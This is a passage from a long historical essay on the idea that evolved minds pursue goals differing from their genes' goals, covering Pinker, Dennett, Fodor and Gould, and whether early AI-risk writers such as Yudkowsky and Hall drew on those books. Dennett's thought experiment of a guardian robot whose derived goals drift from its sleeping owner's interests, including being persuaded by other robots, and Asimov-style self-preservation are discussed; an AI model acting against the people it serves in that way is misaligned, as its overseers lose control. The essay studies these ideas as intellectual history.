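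Pinker warns readers against taking the genes' goals for "our deepest, truest, most hidden motives". In both the book and the article, he writes that genes are "a play within a play", not the players' inner monologue. He told Rose's audience that genes are not the unconscious mind. Wright describes the conscious mind as a press agent for hidden purposes, which makes this mistake tempting, and Pinker guards against it much more carefully.

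Pinker denies that selfish genes must build selfish people, any more than blueprints must specify blue buildings. Like Ridley, he thinks that an emotion can be useful to genes precisely because it is sincere. He compares passions to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will destroy everyone if a war begins and which nobody can switch off. Using the machine would be pointless, but knowing that it exists should deter attackers. He suggests that passions deter in a similar way. If everyone knows that a man will take revenge even when it does him more harm than good, people will think twice about cheating him. This works only if he really wants revenge and can't reason himself out of it.

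### What should a robot want?

Pinker opens the first chapter of *How the Mind Works* by asking why fiction has so many robots and real life has none like them. He answers that seeing, walking and common sense are very hard engineering problems, and that people overlook the difficulty because their own brains solve them without any feeling of effort. To show how hard common sense is, he retells Dennett's story about a robot that has to fetch a spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it.

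The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls out the wagon. The bomb is on the wagon too, and the robot failed to work out that pulling the wagon would bring out the bomb. Its designers build another robot that considers all the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while it is still working through irrelevant ones, such as the number of times the wheels will turn. They teach a third robot to tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, and it sits sorting millions of them into lists while the bomb ticks. Philosophers call this the frame problem, and they hadn't noticed it until AI researchers tried to program common sense.

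Even with the frame problem solved, a robot that can see, move and reason will do nothing without a motive, so Pinker asks what a robot should want. The classic answer is the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders unless this would cause harm, and they must protect their own existence unless this conflicts with the other two laws.

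Pinker praises Asimov for noticing that self-preservation "does not automatically emerge in a complex system" and that someone has to build it in. He says a robot that lets itself fall apart is just as easy to build, and that many of the world's most intelligent machines are missiles, which destroy themselves when they do their job.

Pinker sees much less need for Asimov's other two laws. He asks why a robot would need an order to obey orders when the original orders should be enough, and why its makers would forbid it to do harm when they could simply never tell it to do any. He thinks Asimov mistook a fact about human minds for a law of the universe. People know how cruel people can be, so they imagine that evil comes with intelligence, as it does in *Frankenstein* and in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, where the computer HAL mutinies. Pinker says that malevolence "does not come free with computation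 but has to be programmed in". He adds that a word processor will never turn wicked, and that it is hard to see what it would gain if it did.

Pinker's argument is relevant to the gap between genes' goals and people's goals because it implies that intelligence alone can't explain any human motive, even the wish to stay alive. Natural selection gave people these motives. Pinker thought Asimov's mistake was anthropomorphism, the assumption that a non-human mind thinks and wants as humans do. The passage on Bickerton describes the opposite mistake, since Bickerton credited birds with a plan that even people don't usually have.

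Pinker means the robot passage to reassure, but he immediately adds that kindness is an engineering problem too. His example is Michael Frayn's comic novel *The Tin Men* (1965), in which engineers put each robot on a raft that can't carry two and watch whether it will sacrifice itself for its companion. The first model does so promptly, but it would do the same for a sack of beans, so the engineers have to teach the next model to work out whether its companion is worth saving. Neither the first model nor the robot that wheels out the bomb is malicious, yet both do the wrong thing. Pinker's reassurance applies only to malice, and AI-risk writers would later worry much more about machines like these, though he was still reassuring in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015).

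A robot may also have reason to protect itself without being separately told to, for instance if its job is to carry something valuable for a long time. Dennett had already imagined a robot with such a job.

### Dennett's sleeping owner

Dennett (1995) tells the story in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, in the section "Safe Passage to the Future" (starting on p. 422) of the chapter "The Evolution of Meanings". In that chapter, he discusses what makes a state of a brain or a machine about something. Many philosophers, including Jerry Fodor and John Searle, hold that people's thoughts are about things in their own right, while a machine's states mean something only because people use them that way, as ink on a page means something only to readers. These two kinds of meaning are called original and derived intentionality, and Dennett thinks the distinction is much less deep than it looks.

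Dennett first gives the example of a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A certain state inside it means "this is a quarter", and the machine makes an error if a metal slug puts it in that state. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, has the same size and weight, and the new owner uses it to sell drinks for quarter-balboas. The mechanism hasn't changed, but its function has, so the same state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and the machine makes an error if an American quarter puts it in that state.

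Dennett asks readers to imagine that they want to see the twenty-fifth century, and that the only way is to lie unconscious for some four hundred years in a capsule that slows the body down. The capsule needs power and protection throughout. Your children will die long before you wake, and you can't rely on more distant descendants to care about you, so you have to build a robot that will look after you.

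You could put the capsule in a fixed installation on a good site with water and sunlight, but it couldn't get out of the way if somebody decided to build a motorway there. Or you could put the capsule inside a big robot that can move about, find energy and keep out of danger. Dennett points out that nature uses both strategies, the first in plants and the second in animals, and in his thought experiment you choose the robot.

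You can't steer the robot while you're unconscious, or foresee four centuries of events well enough to leave it complete instructions. It therefore needs the autonomy to recognize sources of energy, notice threats and make its own plans as things change. You'll want to keep the design economical, with the robot able to make only the distinctions it will probably need. If other people copy your idea, their robots will compete with yours for the same supplies, and yours will do better if it can make alliances and judge which of the others to trust.

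A robot like that forms goals you never gave it. It starts with one ultimate goal, keeping you alive, and works out smaller goals from that one and its present situation. It may pursue some of these for a century, and some will be mistakes. Another robot may persuade it to join a cause that does you no good, or even one in which it destroys itself with you inside. All its preferences derive from the ones you installed, but nothing guarantees that they still serve you, and you will be asleep and unable to object.

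Dennett gives philosophers like Fodor and Searle a choice. They can insist that the robot's states have no meaning of their own, however far it has strayed, because you built it to serve your purposes. But natural selection built people as vehicles for genes, so by the same reasoning people's thoughts get all their meaning from genes, which don't think at all. Anyone who finds that absurd has to give up the premise and accept, as Dennett recommends, that an elaborate enough artefact can have meanings and interests of its own, as a person can, even though both were built to serve someone or something else.

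Dennett's robot story therefore supports a stronger conclusion about people than Pinker's article does. Pinker says that people's goals differ from their genes' goals. Dennett adds that where a goal came from doesn't determine whose goal it is. A mother's concern for her child exists because it helped genes spread, but it is still hers, just as the robot's century-long project belongs to the robot.

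Dennett took the main idea for his story of a robot and its sleeping owner from the survival machines in Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. The book also explains why the owner has to be asleep. Genes act slowly, by directing the making of proteins, while an animal has to act within seconds, so genes must do their work in advance, like someone who writes a chess program and then has to leave it to play alone. Dennett reversed the comparison. His readers begin as the sleeping owner, anxious about the robot's loyalty, and then learn that they are the robot. Dawkins also influenced Pinker a good deal. In an essay about Dawkins, Pinker recalls being "immediately gripped" by ideas about life that were richer versions of his own ideas about the mind.

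Dennett had told the story some years before 1995, in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), a paper that also came out in a sourcebook on the foundations of artificial intelligence. An AI researcher could have read it there without opening a popular book. Philosophers weren't impressed at first. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says he was "dumfounded" at how readily they dismissed the suggestion that we are survival machines for our genes, since the biology behind it "is not even controversial".

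The robot is an imperfect model of a person, even though the biology is uncontroversial. It knows its mission from the start and reasons from it, which makes it much more like a fitness-maximizer than Tooby and Cosmides think any animal is. Its goals diverge from its owner's because it reasons badly or because others persuade it to change them. People's goals differ from their genes' goals because selection never gave them the genes' goal and instead gave them a taste for sugar and sex.

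Selection also keeps working on animals. Those whose wants lead them too far from reproduction leave fewer descendants, so later generations slowly shift back toward it, while a single robot with a single owner has no later generations. Dennett doesn't estimate how likely such a robot is to stray, and for his purpose he only has to show that it could.

### Mitchell and Gould on the evidence

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who works on artificial intelligence, examined Pinker's case in *Can Evolution Explain How the Mind Works?* (1999). She found his book fascinating and the project worthwhile, but she thought his argument rested on three assumptions that had not been established: that the mind consists of many specialized "organs", that each organ is an adaptation produced by natural selection, and that selection shaped them while our ancestors were hunting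 and gathering on the African savannah.

Her example of the method is an experiment that Pinker also describes. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides read D, F, 3 and 7. He asked which cards they had to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is the D and the 7, because only a card with a D and a number other than 3 can break the rule. Most people chose the D alone, or the D and the 3.

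Later experimenters gave people a rule with the same logic, asking them to imagine tending a bar where anyone drinking beer must be at least eighteen. The cards showed beer, coke, age 25 and age 16. This time most people correctly chose the beer and the sixteen-year-old. Further experiments suggested that the familiar objects did not fully explain the improvement. Cosmides proposed that people do well when the task is to catch a cheat. Our ancestors traded favours, and those who couldn't spot people who took favours without returning them would have lost out, so selection may have built a mechanism for detecting cheats.

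An experimenter can vary this task and see whether the prediction holds. Mitchell is more worried about explanations that nobody knows how to test, and one of them follows from the same arithmetic as Hamilton's rule. A mother is equally related to all her children, so, other things being equal, her genes do best if she gives a meal to the child who gains most from it. But a child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full brother or sister, so its genes do better if it keeps the meal, unless the other child would gain more than twice as much. If the meal is worth 2 to the older child and 3 to the baby, the mother's genes do better if the baby gets it, but the older child's genes do better if the older child keeps it, since half of 3 is less than 2.

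Pinker then suggests that young children may have evolved ways of keeping their parents apart at night, to delay the birth of a rival sibling. Mitchell calls his hypotheses of this kind plausible and even elegant, but hard to test, because nobody knows which brain structures produce the behaviour or how far selection can shape them. She likens them to Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, such as the one explaining how the leopard got its spots.

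Pinker's general defence is that only natural selection can produce complex organs that are improbably good at something. Mitchell answers that nobody has said exactly what counts as a complex organ. Pinker treats language as one, but allows that music and art may be by-products, although they too presumably depend on complex machinery. She also doubts the importance of the savannah. Two of Pinker's critics, Jeremy Ahouse and Robert Berwick, had remarked that our ancestors spent over 99 per cent of their evolutionary history in a warm, salty sea.

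These objections are serious for particular explanations, but much less so for the gap between genes' goals and people's goals. To show that people want things that no longer spread their genes, it's enough that selection built the mind under conditions unlike today's and didn't give it reproduction as a goal. The argument doesn't depend on when each mechanism evolved or whether the mind consists of many mental organs or a few.

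The quarrel with Stephen Jay Gould was similar, though he attacked much more fiercely. Dennett's book had criticized him at length, and in June 1997 Gould replied with two essays in The New York Review of Books. In the second, he dismissed Wright's account of the sweet tooth as guesswork. He called Dennett a "Darwinian fundamentalist". Mitchell, who lists the exchange, also quotes Gould's verdict of "simplistic dogmatism". Dennett answered in the Review in August and Pinker in October.

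Gould's main charge was that such writers explain nearly everything by natural selection and forget that evolution also works in other ways. His favourite alternative was the spandrel, a trait that arises as a side effect of some other change. The word comes from architecture, where it means the space left over between an arch and its frame. Gould suggested that selection made the human brain big, but that most of what the brain can do may consist of spandrels.

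In the debate with Rose, who made much the same charge, Pinker called the ultra-Darwinian "a mythical creature". He said he believed only some of our thoughts and feelings were adaptive, and that dreams, religion, art, music and school mathematics were by-products. In his book he complains that explanations appealing to drift or some obscure dynamic are the ones nobody can test. Mitchell partly agrees with each side. She says Gould had no evidence for his conjecture about the brain, and Pinker had little for many of his.

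Even if Gould were right that most human abilities are side effects, people's goals would still differ from their genes' goals. Many of the things people care about, such as music or philosophy, would never have helped a gene, so the gap would be even wider than Pinker says.

### Fodor's charge of conspiracy

Jerry Fodor agreed with Pinker that thinking is computation, a theory Fodor had done as much as anyone to develop, and that much of the mind is innate, but he rejected Pinker's Darwinism. In *The Trouble with Psychological Darwinism*, Fodor (1998) reviewed Pinker's book for the London Review of Books together with one by the psychologist Henry Plotkin.

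One of Fodor's objections concerns how minds evolve. A giraffe with a slightly longer neck can reach slightly higher fruit, so it is easy to see how selection could lengthen necks step by step. But nobody knows how an ape's behaviour changes when its brain gets a little bigger or more folded. Fodor suggests that such a change might be enough to turn an ape into a human. If a small change in the brain could produce a very large change in the mind, the mind's complexity would be no evidence that selection built it piece by piece.

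Pinker replied in 2005, after Fodor had repeated the argument in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*. A lucky change might make a brain more complicated, he says, but not better at choosing mates or avoiding poison. The chemical signals that guide a growing nerve can't respond to how the whole animal will fare in its world, but selection can, over generations. Fodor had said that nobody could pair the names and numbers in a telephone directory at random and expect them to come out right, but Pinker thinks the same is true of mechanisms that have to fit their surroundings.

 

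Fodor had already conceded in his review that a mind made up mostly of innate modules must have evolved gradually under selection, because modules contain so much specialized information that it would be a miracle if it had got into the brain by luck. But he doubts that the mind is built that way. In *Fodor on Cognition, Modularity, and Adaptationism* (2003), a critical examination of Fodor's attacks, Samir Okasha notes that Fodor made an exception for language, which he took to be a module but not one that would have needed selection.

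Fodor also objects to the goal gap itself. He calls psychological Darwinism "a kind of conspiracy theory" because it explains what people do by an interest that they don't acknowledge. As he describes it, you thought you cared about your child's welfare, but your genes were conspiring to propagate themselves. Freud similarly explained slips of the tongue by wishes that the speaker sincerely denies.

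Fodor doubts that such explanations can be supported. Jones might carry an umbrella in the rain because he wants to stay dry or because he wants to return it to its owner, so the fact that he is carrying it doesn't show which he wants. In the same way, looking after your children would make sense if you wanted to spread your genes, but also if you wanted your children to be well. People must want some things for their own sake, or they would have no reason to want anything else, and Fodor asks why their children's welfare shouldn't be one of those things.

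Pinker would agree with Fodor that parents love their children without a further motive hidden behind that love. That is the point of the line about the play within a play in the book Fodor was reviewing. Fodor's umbrella example is a good argument for the strong version of the goal gap, because if love of children explains everything parents do for them, there is no need to add a secret wish for gene copies.

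Fodor's criticism of Pinker's remarks on friendship is stronger. Pinker writes that you value a friend because the friend would have "a selfish stake" in getting you out of trouble. This is consistent with the rest of the book if "because" introduces the reason selection made people capable of friendship. If it introduces your own motive for valuing the friend, Pinker is making the mistake he warns against, and it is an unkind view of friendship. Pinker's long reply of 2005 deals with Fodor's later book and doesn't take up the charge.

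## The case that AI writers got the idea from the popular books

Eliezer Yudkowsky had certainly read Wright. In *Recommended Rationalist Reading*, he names three books on evolution among those that mattered most to his thinking. He lists *The Moral Animal* first, as the popular introduction, followed by *The Adapted Mind*, the 1992 volume containing Tooby and Cosmides's chapter, and Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. He leaves out Pinker, Dennett, Ridley and Dawkins. One reader replied by advising people against Wright. Yudkowsky first published the list on 1 October 2007, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Recommended Rationalist Reading*, a notice from a later project to reread his posts in order.

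Nobody seems to have argued in print that the early writers on AI risk got the idea of a gap between genes' goals and people's goals from popular books. The case has to be built from reading lists, bibliographies and old mailing-list messages, and it is strongest for Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky taught himself, without a university library or a supervisor to point him to the research literature. He was fifteen when Wright's bestseller was new, and a teenager in that position was much more likely to pick it up than a long academic collection from Oxford University Press. Wright would have given him the general idea and shown him where to find more, since the book quotes Tooby and Cosmides by name on this point. On this account, reading Wright made Yudkowsky want to read *The Adapted Mind*, where he found the sentence about adaptation-executers that he later quoted. He also kept using Wright, and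 quoted a paragraph from him in 2009.

The argument's weak point is its reliance on the order of Yudkowsky's list, since someone recommending books to beginners puts the easiest first, whichever he read first himself. The *Suggested reading* page of the UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology lists a very similar set of general introductions, including *The Adapted Mind*, Pinker's *How the Mind Works* and Williams. UCSB is Tooby and Cosmides's own university, and their colleagues presumably chose the books as a sensible course of study. Yudkowsky's three are the same, except that Wright replaces Pinker. Someone who started with the technical books and added a readable one later could have written the same list.

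A reading list is good evidence that its author had access to a book, and sometimes of roughly when. It can't show where an idea came from, especially when several books on the list contain it. Wright and *The Adapted Mind* both state the gap between genes' goals and people's goals outright, and Williams provides most of what a careful reader would need to work it out. If Yudkowsky had listed only Wright, the inference that he got the idea from Wright would be much safer.

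Yudkowsky had made an earlier list, the "Bookshelf" page on his website. A questioner mentions it in *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 Video Q&A*, by which time it was ten years old, so it dates from about 2000, and carried a warning that it was obsolete. Its titles would be better evidence than those of 2007, because he chose them before he had written most of what he is known for.

### What the Extropians were reading

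In the 1990s Yudkowsky did much of his arguing on the mailing list of the Extropians, a loose movement of people who hoped that technology would let them live far longer and think far better. *The Extropian Creed* traces the group to *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and T. O. Morrow started in 1988 with a first edition of 50 copies. The magazine covered life extension, machine intelligence and copying minds into computers, along with science fiction. The e-mail list followed in 1991.

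Yudkowsky was using the vocabulary of evolutionary biology there by the end of 1996, when he was seventeen. After another member attacked what he called the cult of self-sacrifice, Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Re: Ethics* that his only reason for still being around was to serve humanity. He added that our emotional nature, "from self-righteousness to love to honor", had evolved to maximize our own inclusive fitness, while an impartial ethics treats all sentient beings alike.

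Yudkowsky contrasts evolved feelings with ethics, which isn't quite the gap between genes' goals and people's goals. Taken literally, the message even implies that love and honour serve their evolutionary function rather well. It does fit *The Moral Animal*, which had come out two years before and also moves from evolved feelings to an impartial ethics. But Yudkowsky mentions no book, the term "inclusive fitness" is Hamilton's, and Dawkins had already urged readers to rebel against their genes in *The Selfish Gene* (1976).

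A message Yudkowsky sent about a month earlier, *Re: Survival ethic (U-Prime)*, is more interesting for the later history of AI risk, and its date rules out one possible source. In it he asked why superintelligent beings, which he called Powers, would "retain an archaic, destructive, and unpleasant imperative like survival". He argued that nobody would threaten them, and that they would all see the same obvious ethical truths and so have nothing to fight about. He told his opponent to stop projecting his own morality and paranoia onto the Powers.

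Like Pinker's passage about Asimov's robots, the message treats the will to survive as something particular to creatures like us, which a mind could lack, and accuses other people of anthropomorphism. Yet Yudkowsky can't have taken any of this from *How the Mind Works*, which appeared later, in 1997. Two writers who thought of minds as products of evolution and followed artificial intelligence could easily make the same remark independently. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring borrowing when a later AI text resembles one of the popular books and there is no other sign of it.

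At this stage Yudkowsky also expected very intelligent minds to agree on what is right, the opposite of the view he became known for. He therefore had no reason to use the gap between genes' goals and people's goals as a warning about machines. Even if he had learned about evolved motives from Wright by 1996, it took him some years to turn the idea into an argument that machines could be dangerous, and Wright's book contains no such argument.

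At least one other member of the list knew Wright's book well enough to quote it. In January 1999, James Ganong wrote on the list that he believed rape, murder and genocide were wrong but had no holy book to cite against them. Badger (1999), in *Re: Subjective Morality*, replied with a quotation from *The Moral Animal*, in which Wright says it is only a slight exaggeration to call nihilism the prevailing moral philosophy in many philosophy departments, and partly blames Darwin. The quotation is about whether morality has any foundation, not about the goals of genes or people, and it was posted more than two years after Yudkowsky's messages.

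The other evidence is weaker. In February 2004 someone forwarded an invitation titled *Fw: Live Chat With Robert Wright* to the successor list, extropy-chat, but the chat was about Wright's later argument that history has a direction. No mention of the four authors has turned up on SL4, the list Yudkowsky founded for discussing superintelligence. If that group had learned about evolution mainly from them, their names would probably appear there fairly often.

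### Hall's bibliography

J. Storrs Hall is the only early writer on the dangers of advanced AI known to have listed Pinker's and Dennett's books as sources. The bibliography of his *Ethics for Machines* (2000) includes *How the Mind Works* and *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, along with Pinker's earlier *The Language Instinct* and Dennett's *The Intentional Stance*. It also includes *The Selfish Gene*, Hamilton's 1964 papers, and books by Richard Alexander and the biologist E. O. Wilson. Wright, Ridley, and Tooby and Cosmides do not appear in it.

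Hall expects machines to become more intelligent than people within decades. He thinks special instructions to protect us would be useless, because the machines would find the loopholes or reprogram themselves. Instead, he argues, they need a conscience, an ethics that is as valuable to them as it is to us. To build one, engineers would have to know how the human conscience works, so he turns to evolution.

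Hall proposes that children learn moral codes the way they learn language. Their brains come prepared to learn grammars of certain kinds, and they learn the one spoken around them. Moral codes vary, partly at random. Groups with a helpful code tend to prosper, and others imitate them, so helpful codes spread, and so do genes that dispose people to obey whatever code they grew up with. Hall sums up this disposition as "follow the rules, and kill those who break them".

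Hall cites Pinker for the language half of this comparison, along with a book by William Calvin and Derek Bickerton. But he says the brain's structures for language needn't be separate "organs", as Pinker called them. He cites Dennett on whether it matters if a machine is really conscious, and borrows his joke that a scholar is a library's way of making another library. For the evolution of morality he relies on other writers, and describes his theory as an attempt to unite the moral philosophers of eighteenth-century Scotland, such as Adam Smith, with Wilson's sociobiology and Dawkins's idea of memes, the units of culture that spread by imitation as genes spread by reproduction.

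Part of Hall's theory has the same structure as the goal gap. He says a moral code exists because it made earlier societies thrive, but people follow it because its rules feel binding, without attending to those results. In his words, humans have "the built-in hardware for obeying rules but not for the general moral ...". With genes in place of codes, this is nearly what Tooby and Cosmides say about adaptation-executers. Hall cites no source for the idea. He could have adapted it from Pinker or Dennett, whose books were on his list, or from Dawkins, or reached it himself, as a computer scientist used to programs that follow rules without representing their purpose.

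Later AI writers would present evolution as a warning, but Hall admires what it produced. He thinks moral codes are "smarter than the people are", because they have absorbed long-term effects that nobody understood, and he complains that people who tinker with their own morality bend it to suit themselves. He wants engineers to copy the arrangement. If they leave it to chance, he expects societies of AIs to evolve consciences eventually, after many of those societies have destroyed themselves by fighting. Hall had certainly come across Pinker and Dennett, but this essay doesn't contain the argument whose origin is in question.

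### What Wright remembers

Yudkowsky was a guest on Wright's podcast in 2010, and in April 2023 Wright (2023) reissued the conversation as *Golden Oldie [2010]: AI, Evolution, and the Singularity*. The conversation took place too late to be a source for the essays Yudkowsky had already published, starting in 2007.

Wright has had good opportunities since then to claim some credit. In October 2025 he recorded *Rationalism and AI Doomerism* with Liron Shapira, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. One segment is titled "Decoding Yudkowsky's key Darwinian metaphor", so Wright knew that an argument about evolution was central to Yudkowsky's case. Another is about Wright's old meeting with Yudkowsky. In June 2026, while promoting a new book about AI, Wright described the meeting again in The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*. He remembered Yudkowsky as still "in transition from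 singularity enthusiast to doomer", though already more doomer than enthusiast. When the interviewer asked how much like science fiction Yudkowsky had seemed, Wright said that Yudkowsky, by his own account, had started out in that realm by reading it as a child.

Wright doesn't mention *The Moral Animal* in that answer. This is mild evidence against the account, or at least a gap in the evidence for it, because authors are usually glad to hear that they inspired somebody and likely to repeat it. But Wright was answering a question about science fiction, and he may never have known what was in Yudkowsky's reading list.

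### Where beginners started

A technical reader who became curious about evolution and the mind around 2000 would probably have come across one of these books early. Academic writers soon named *The Moral Animal*, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* and *How the Mind Works* among the books that had made evolutionary psychology prominent. Universities also taught from them. *Robert Wright, The Moral Animal*, a set of discussion points for a course at the University of California, San Diego, covers the book chapter by chapter.

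Ordinary readers got much the same advice. In May 2007, a few months before Yudkowsky's list, *Have we caveman brains?* (Bookhouse, 2007) asked members of the website MetaFilter where a layman should begin, and the first answer opened with *How the Mind Works*. *What are the best books on evolutionary psychology?*, a LessWrong post, also sends beginners to Pinker. For a survey of the whole field, it recommends David Buss's handbook over "the usual SI recommendations". SI was the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, which evidently had a standard set of books on the subject by then. *Evolutionary Psychology Book Recommendations*, by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, lists *The Moral Animal* first under "Start here" and puts *The Selfish Gene* in the second group.

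Ridley comes up least often. *Books on the Evolution of Morality*, a review essay for teachers, calls his book *The Origins of Virtue* perhaps the most approachable on its subject, but neither Hall nor Yudkowsky listed it.

Lists from the LessWrong community are harder to interpret. Goodreads readers have filed both *The Moral Animal* and *The Adapted Mind* under the label *Lesswrong*, but these are two of the three evolution books Yudkowsky recommended in 2007, so the label may reflect little more than people following his advice. Some readers regretted following it. One complaint on the forum was that Wright had too many just-so stories, which was also Mitchell's complaint about Pinker.

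The same problem affects the clearest statement by an AI-safety researcher. In *My intellectual influences* (2020), Richard Ngo says that the continuity between humans and other animals is central to his view of the world, though he is suspicious of many particular claims in evolutionary psychology. These ideas shaped his views on naturalistic ethics through several sources, of which he calls *The Moral Animal* perhaps the most central. He acknowledges Wright much more explicitly than anything known from the early writers does, but for a view of ethics rather than for the goal gap. His long reading list includes *The Selfish Gene*, three books by Pinker and two by Dennett, but nothing by Ridley and neither of the 1990s Dennett books that discuss the goal gap. It also includes *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, Yudkowsky's collected essays. By 2020 a newcomer could learn about the goal gap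 there, as part of an argument about AI, without reading a popular book on evolution.

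## The case that AI writers got the idea from the technical literature

When Yudkowsky explained the gap between genes' goals and people's goals in his own work, he credited scholars. He quoted Tooby and Cosmides's 1992 chapter in 2001, 2002 and 2007, naming them each time, and the passages he drew on are many pages apart. No evidence as definite has turned up for Wright from before the reading list of October 2007.

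### The blob and the adding machine

In September 2000 Yudkowsky interrupted a long paper on building an AI to write what he expected to be a short one on making it benevolent. Yudkowsky (2001) announced the first draft on 18 April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. The draft was more than twice as long as the rest of the original paper, and its table of contents already included "The story of a blob" and "Selfishness is an evolved trait".

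The official version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out on 15 June and distinguishes goal-oriented behaviour from goal-oriented cognition. A creature shows goal-oriented behaviour if its actions steer the world towards some describable state, whatever goes on inside it. It has goal-oriented cognition if it also represents the state it wants and the current state of the world, and chooses actions that it expects to bring about the state it wants.

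The blob has neither at first. It is a bit of chemistry inside a membrane, drifting in an ancient sea. It works best at 80 degrees Fahrenheit (about 27 Celsius) but can't do anything to stay at that temperature. Many blobs freeze or burn, and the rest grow and divide. Then a random mutation makes a blob's membrane jerk whenever a certain reaction occurs inside it. The jerking uses energy, but it happens to push the blob into water where fewer rivals have eaten the nutrients. Its descendants soon outnumber the blobs that stay put.

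Yudkowsky says this swimming blob still has no goal, because it heads into a crowd of rivals or a volcanic vent as readily as away from one. A later mutation makes one side of the membrane contract in water above 83 degrees, which turns the blob away from heat. Its movement now depends on its surroundings and tends towards one result, so he calls its behaviour goal-oriented. Over many generations the trigger falls from 83 degrees to 81, and a matching reflex against cold appears, with a trigger that rises from 72 to 79. The blob ends up behaving as if it wanted to be at 80 degrees, though nothing in it represents that temperature.

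The adding machine illustrates the same point, but its behavior looks more purposeful. It moves through an imaginary universe of numbers, comes to 62, and adds 5 to make 67. An observer can't conclude much from this, since the machine may add 5 to everything. But if it then adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, the observer will suspect that its goal is 67 and predict that it will add 3 to 64. The observer may also suppose that the machine stores the number 67 and subtracts to work out how much to add.

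But the machine could have come about in another way. Suppose that reaching 67 helps it reproduce. Its ancestors may have crawled about at random until one of them acquired the reflex of adding 4 to 63. Later generations acquired reflexes for 60, 62, 64, 65 and 66, one at a time. None has yet acquired the right one for 61, so when the machine comes to 61 it adds 8 and gets 69. This would surprise anyone who thought the machine was pursuing 67, but someone who thought of it as a bundle of reflexes would see only a case that selection hadn't dealt with yet.

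Here Yudkowsky quotes Tooby and Cosmides as saying that organisms are "best viewed as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers". They wrote "best thought of as", and he also dropped an "as" later in the sentence, probably because he was quoting from memory. He did give the reference, though. In *The Moral Animal*, Wright quotes the next sentence of the 1992 chapter, about selection being unable to "see" an individual in a specific situation, so Yudkowsky didn't get his line from that passage in Wright. By 2001 he had seen the chapter itself, or at least someone else's quotation from it.

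His story combines two kinds of machine that Tooby and Cosmides distinguish. A machine that stores the number 67 and subtracts has a goal, but that goal is 67, not reproduction. If conditions changed so that 68 helped reproduction most, the machine would still aim for 67.

| Kind of machine | What it does at 61 | What happens when 68 becomes the best number |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle of reflexes | Adds 8 and gets 69 | Each reflex has to change separately, over many generations |
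| General mechanism aimed at 67 | Adds 6 and gets 67 | It goes on making 67 until one mutation changes its target |
| Fitness-maximizer | Adds 6 and gets 67 | It works out that 68 is now better and starts making 68 |

Yudkowsky describes the bundle of reflexes in detail and remarks that the general mechanism would need to mutate only once, "but genes are not permitted to plan ahead". He calls the alternative to the bundle a fitness-maximizer, though a machine aimed at 67 would behave the same way at 61. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people have some mechanisms of the middle kind, with goals such as staying warm, and deny only that anyone has the kind in the bottom row.

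He also gives a different reason for the gap than Tooby and Cosmides, who think a goal of maximizing fitness is probably impossible to build into any computational system. In the universe of numbers, nothing prevents a better design. The machine lacks one because selection adds whatever helps at the moment. This reason was more useful to someone writing about AI, since engineers can plan ahead. In the next chapter, he uses the evolutionary account to argue that an AI need not be selfish.

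### What *Levels of Organization* took from the chapter

Yudkowsky relied on Tooby and Cosmides even more heavily in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a paper for an academic collection on AI. Its opening part sets out to place the study of general intelligence within their Integrated Causal Model, a proposal for connecting the social sciences with biology. In this model, evolved, specialized mechanisms in people's minds produce culture. Tooby and Cosmides contrasted it with what they called the Standard Social Science Model, in which the mind is a general-purpose learner that takes nearly all its contents from the surrounding culture.

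Yudkowsky describes the Integrated Causal Model as the modern, population-genetic understanding of evolution. That isn't quite right, since biologists had worked out population genetics decades before Tooby and Cosmides applied it. But someone who learned much of his evolutionary theory from their chapter could easily make that mistake.

Yudkowsky mainly wanted evolutionary psychology to supply an argument against his own field. He thought AI researchers suffered from "physics envy", the search for a single simple process behind intelligence, and he blamed this partly on the influence of the Standard Social Science Model. One of his examples is EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought other programmers should have reused its design, but they treated it as a failed hypothesis about what intelligence is and moved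 on to the next one.

To support this he quoted three sentences from Tooby and Cosmides's 1992 chapter, which say that studying organisms is more like reverse engineering than physics, because evolution has no particular tendency to build on simple and general principles. The only difference is that his quotation has "organisms" where the original has "organization", so he almost certainly had the text in front of him this time.

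The passage is on page 61 of *The Adapted Mind*. The sentence about adaptation-executers is on page 54, and the discussion of why people share the same complex adaptations, which he also used, is on pages 78 and 79, so he can't have picked all of this up from one famous line quoted somewhere else.

Yudkowsky also shared Tooby and Cosmides's contrast between evolution and engineering. They compare an evolving species to a ship that can never go into dry dock, so every improvement has to be made plank by plank without sinking it, while engineers can start with a clean drawing board. Yudkowsky says in his paper that a human designer can plan several new parts together, while evolution adds a part only if it brings an immediate advantage. The philosopher Colin Allen objected to a later statement of the contrast, in a comment printed with Yudkowsky (2012), *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Allen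 said that engineers also modify inherited designs, and go through cycles of testing and refinement much as evolution does. This is a fair correction, but engineers, unlike evolution, can accept a design that works worse today because they expect to improve it next year.

### Why nearly everyone has a complete eye

The argument Yudkowsky took from pages 78 and 79 explains why people are so alike in their complex parts. Tooby and Cosmides argue that building a complex organ takes many genes working together, and that sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If people differed much in those genes, their children would be like an engine built from Honda and Toyota parts. The parts have to match in shape, though their colour can vary without harm.

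Yudkowsky added numbers. He imagines a simplified world in which an eye needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. One person in five carries each gene, and having one makes no difference to the chance of having another. The chance that somebody has all five is

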